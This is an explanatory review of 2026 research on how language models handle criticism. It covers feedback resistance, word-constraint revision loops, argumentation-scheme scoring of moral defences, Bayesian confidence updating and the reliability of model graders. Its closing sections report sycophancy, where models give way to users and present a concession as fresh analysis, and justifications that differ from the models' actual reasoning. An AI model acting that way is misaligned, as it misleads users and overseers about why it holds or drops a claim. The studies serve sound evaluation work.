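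Detailed criticism raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, to 73%, 27 points higher than when the critic only told it that it was wrong. But every model levelled off below its *target accuracy*, the level it would have reached by using all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short on the AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA's science questions.

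The team used another model to sort the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved, and it agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. In 63% to 100% of the unsolved problems, depending on the test and the version of Claude, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. Most of the rest involved faulty feedback.

*Feedback Friction* calls this "resistance", a label that covers both inability and stubbornness. No model got more than 20% of multiplication problems right under altered rules of arithmetic, probably because understanding where a calculation went wrong is easier than carrying it out correctly. Some of the behaviour looks like stubbornness. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after the critic had told them those were wrong, when trying the others would have worked. Forcing them to avoid earlier answers helped but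 did not close the gap. The team found no link between resistance and the models' confidence, how familiar the subject was, or how many steps a problem needed.

Criticism can be wrong or vague, so Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used tasks where a simple program could list every remaining fault. Models had to write text with an exact number of words, with certain words in certain places, or with limits on its sentences. Each kind of task had 480 cases. After each draft the program reported all the violations, and the model could revise up to eight times.

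Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 99.0% of the time. Size did not explain the differences between the smaller models, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft did not explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and other small models started from identical drafts, Llama's success rate was at least 42 percentage points higher.

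In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier conversation helped two models break out of these loops more often, by 42 and 49 percentage points, but raised their success rates by only 11 and 5 points. A model can respond to an objection, and even change the right thing, without reaching an acceptable answer.

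The best models now have almost no trouble with corrections as explicit as these. They may still struggle with a sound objection to a long chain of reasoning, where working out what to change is most of the task. Both studies tested only criticism of work that was really wrong, so a model that obeyed every critic would have done well. The manager would also need to know how the same model behaves when a critic wrongly reports a missed clash.

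### Scoring a defence when nobody knows the answer

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which claims are right. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tried to avoid that requirement. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred solution and scored how well each model defended whatever verdict it reached.

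The method uses *argumentation schemes*, common patterns of reasoning that Walton and others have catalogued. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* about where such arguments tend to fail. Suppose a model says the village hall should turn away a loud band because neighbours need their sleep. This is *value-based practical reasoning*, which recommends an action because it serves some value. A critic might ask whether an earlier finishing time would protect their sleep just as well, or whether the hall has other values to consider.

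The procedure has four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification that the model presents to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and rewrites its critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
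4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently score the answers.

The scores follow Govier's conditions for a good argument. For each answer, the judges decide whether its claims are *acceptable* (reasonable to believe), *relevant* to the conclusion, and together adequate *grounds* for it. They then assess the whole defence for acceptability, relevance and *sufficiency*, which is whether it deals adequately with the questions as a set. Each criterion scores 0 if unmet, 0.5 if partly met and 1 if fully met, and a defence fails if it scores 0 on any of them. The judges also rate *commitment stability*, or how far the model kept to one position, but this doesn't affect the other scores.

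| Model | Average score | Defences with a failure | Commitment stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 |
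| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 |

The models almost never gave irrelevant answers. They failed mainly on grounds and sufficiency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of the failures. Claude's average matched DeepSeek's even though Claude failed more than ten times as often, so comparing averages alone would have hidden the difference.

Defences with poor grounds were about as long as the others but hedged more, using words such as "might" and "could" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the others. The model contradicted or abandoned its original argument outright in only 2.1% of cases. More often, it answered a critical question by making its claim more conditional.

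Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric doesn't measure whether such a retreat is justified. A model that says "it depends on how loud the band is" may be dodging the question or raising an important consideration. These dilemmas were chosen because they are hard, so an honest adviser should hedge somewhat. Claude's low scores could reflect evasiveness or good judgement, and the figures don't show which.

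The scores are even weaker evidence of truth, and none can be converted into a probability that the verdict is right. Two models could defend opposite verdicts and both score 0.9. A low score is still informative when a defence contradicts itself, because the model can't be right in everything it has said. A defence that rests on a false premise should also score low, provided the judges notice.

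Running the same procedure on questions with known answers would test whether a high score is evidence that a claim is right. It would be if right claims usually scored above 0.8 and wrong ones usually did not. If both scored about the same, the procedure would measure only skill at defending claims.

### Known facts, graded reasons and changing confidence

Checking outcomes against known facts is the most dependable way to fill in the table of when a system holds its position and when it gives way, but it can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested models that look for errors in other models' reasoning. When shown the certified answer, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the previously passed solutions that reached the right answer despite a critical flaw. Seeing the answer also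 led some models to withdraw correct objections to flawed reasoning.

A cleverer outcome test is to change the facts and check whether the answer changes when it should. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small edits to the premises of logic problems. Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of the original problems correctly but only 47% of the edited ones. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B got 40% of the edited problems right by answering "Uncertain" every time, which happened to be correct when the edit had removed the support for a conclusion. Such tests therefore need cases where withdrawing the claim is the wrong response. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) includes such cases and finds that models tend to change an answer when it loses one piece of support, even if it is still justified.

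Grading each answer for relevance and grounds assesses the reasons directly, and it works on questions without known answers. It also shows where a defence is weak, which a count of right and wrong answers does not. But it requires a grader who can recognise good grounds, and it may favour polished writing.

Confidence can reveal movement that a yes or no hides. A model might hold its claim after both a feeble objection and a strong one, but become much less sure after the strong one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared such movements with what Bayes' theorem requires. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then reported the choice of an adviser with a stated accuracy. If the model's confidence in its choice was p, and an adviser who is right with probability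 r disagreed, its new confidence should be

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

When an adviser disagrees with a model's answer, the model's confidence should drop from 75% to about 56% if the adviser is right 70% of the time, and to 25% if the adviser is right 90% of the time. An adviser who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence.

The models departed from this standard in two ways. They gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed. They were also less likely to change an answer when they could see that they had given it. Gemma 3 12B changed its choice 13% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33% when the researchers had hidden it. These biases have opposite effects, so a model could change its answer about as often as it should while weighing the evidence badly.

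Real objections do not come with a percentage showing how likely they are to be right, so someone would first have to measure how often each kind of objection is right. It is also unclear which confidence to measure. Tran compared four measures on the same conversations, including the confidence a model states, the probability it assigns to its own wording, and the probability it assigns to its answer being true. The measures often disagreed. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on even when accuracy was rising, while the probability of the wording often rose. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), stated confidence declined round by round before a model changed its answer, which could be a useful warning. But asking for a confidence score changed how easily some models gave way.

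These methods work best in combination. Where the facts are known, a tester can check whether graded scores or changes in confidence correlate with being right, then use whichever does on similar questions where the facts are missing. It is uncertain how far the correlation holds on harder questions.

### Who grades

Without an answer key, a judge has to decide whether an objection was sound and the answer good enough. Henselmans and colleagues' two judging models agreed on whether a defence had any failure in 89.6% of cases, and people settled the other 352. This agreement is evidence of consistency, but two judges with similar training may favour the same kinds of argument. Both judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested. GPT-5.4 received the best scores. Claude marked its own defences harshly, and GPT-5.4 failed them on sufficiency at nearly the same rate, so simple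 favouritism is unlikely to explain Claude's result, though some bias towards GPT-5.4 remains possible.

Two other studies give reason for caution about model graders. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that earlier studies had classed as strong or weak, and most of the models did not reliably rate the strong ones higher. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether real arguments would change a person's belief, and their judgments agreed only slightly with human labels. Human reactions are an imperfect standard, since people also fall for weak arguments. But a grader needs to tell strong arguments from weak ones to judge whether a system gave way to the right ones.

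Experts could grade a sample, but they might disagree about moral and political questions. Henselmans and colleagues suggest bringing in the people a decision affects. If the band and the neighbours took part in the exchange, they could say whether a concession met their complaint. Their acceptance would show that the decision was justifiable to them, which is valuable in itself, but not that a factual claim behind it, such as how far the noise carries, was true.

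*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes that a recommendation has more warrant when its support persists across a wider range of relevant circumstances. A tester might change details of the dilemma that should not matter and check whether the recommendation stays the same. This standard relies less on anyone's verdict, but someone still has to decide which details are relevant, and a mistaken system can also be consistent.

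### Stated reasons and real ones

A system usually explains why it kept its claim or gave it up, but the explanation often doesn't match what it does. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models in Lee's experiments, opened about 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, yet it gave up only 20% of its right answers. Kim and Khashabi noticed the opposite pattern in their transcripts, where models that gave way seldom apologised and instead changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer, so a reader could mistake a concession for a fresh analysis. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise finds that writing out reasoning usually makes models less sycophantic but can also disguise the sycophancy that remains.

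Henselmans and colleagues compared models' reasoning before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the reasoning and the justification used different argument schemes in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend, though the models could see more text when they defended it. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so nobody outside OpenAI could make the comparison for that model. Even visible reasoning may not accurately reflect what produced the verdict.

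Experiments can show why a model keeps its claim better than the model's explanations can. If a model says it is keeping a claim because of an argument, a tester can replace the argument and see whether the model still keeps the claim. Huang and Zhang did something like this by placing prepared text in the model's earlier turn. In some models, a written rationale made a moral verdict harder to shift, but text of the same length that claimed careful thought without giving an argument had much of the same effect. On the arithmetic problems, a planted calculation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. These models therefore kept their answers partly because the earlier turn contained something that looked like reasoning.

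This measurement matters most when the user can't check the answer herself. A manager who believes the program works because the model defended it needs to know that the model would have conceded to a sound objection. She could learn that from a record of how the model responded to sound and unsound objections on similar programs, but not from an explanation.
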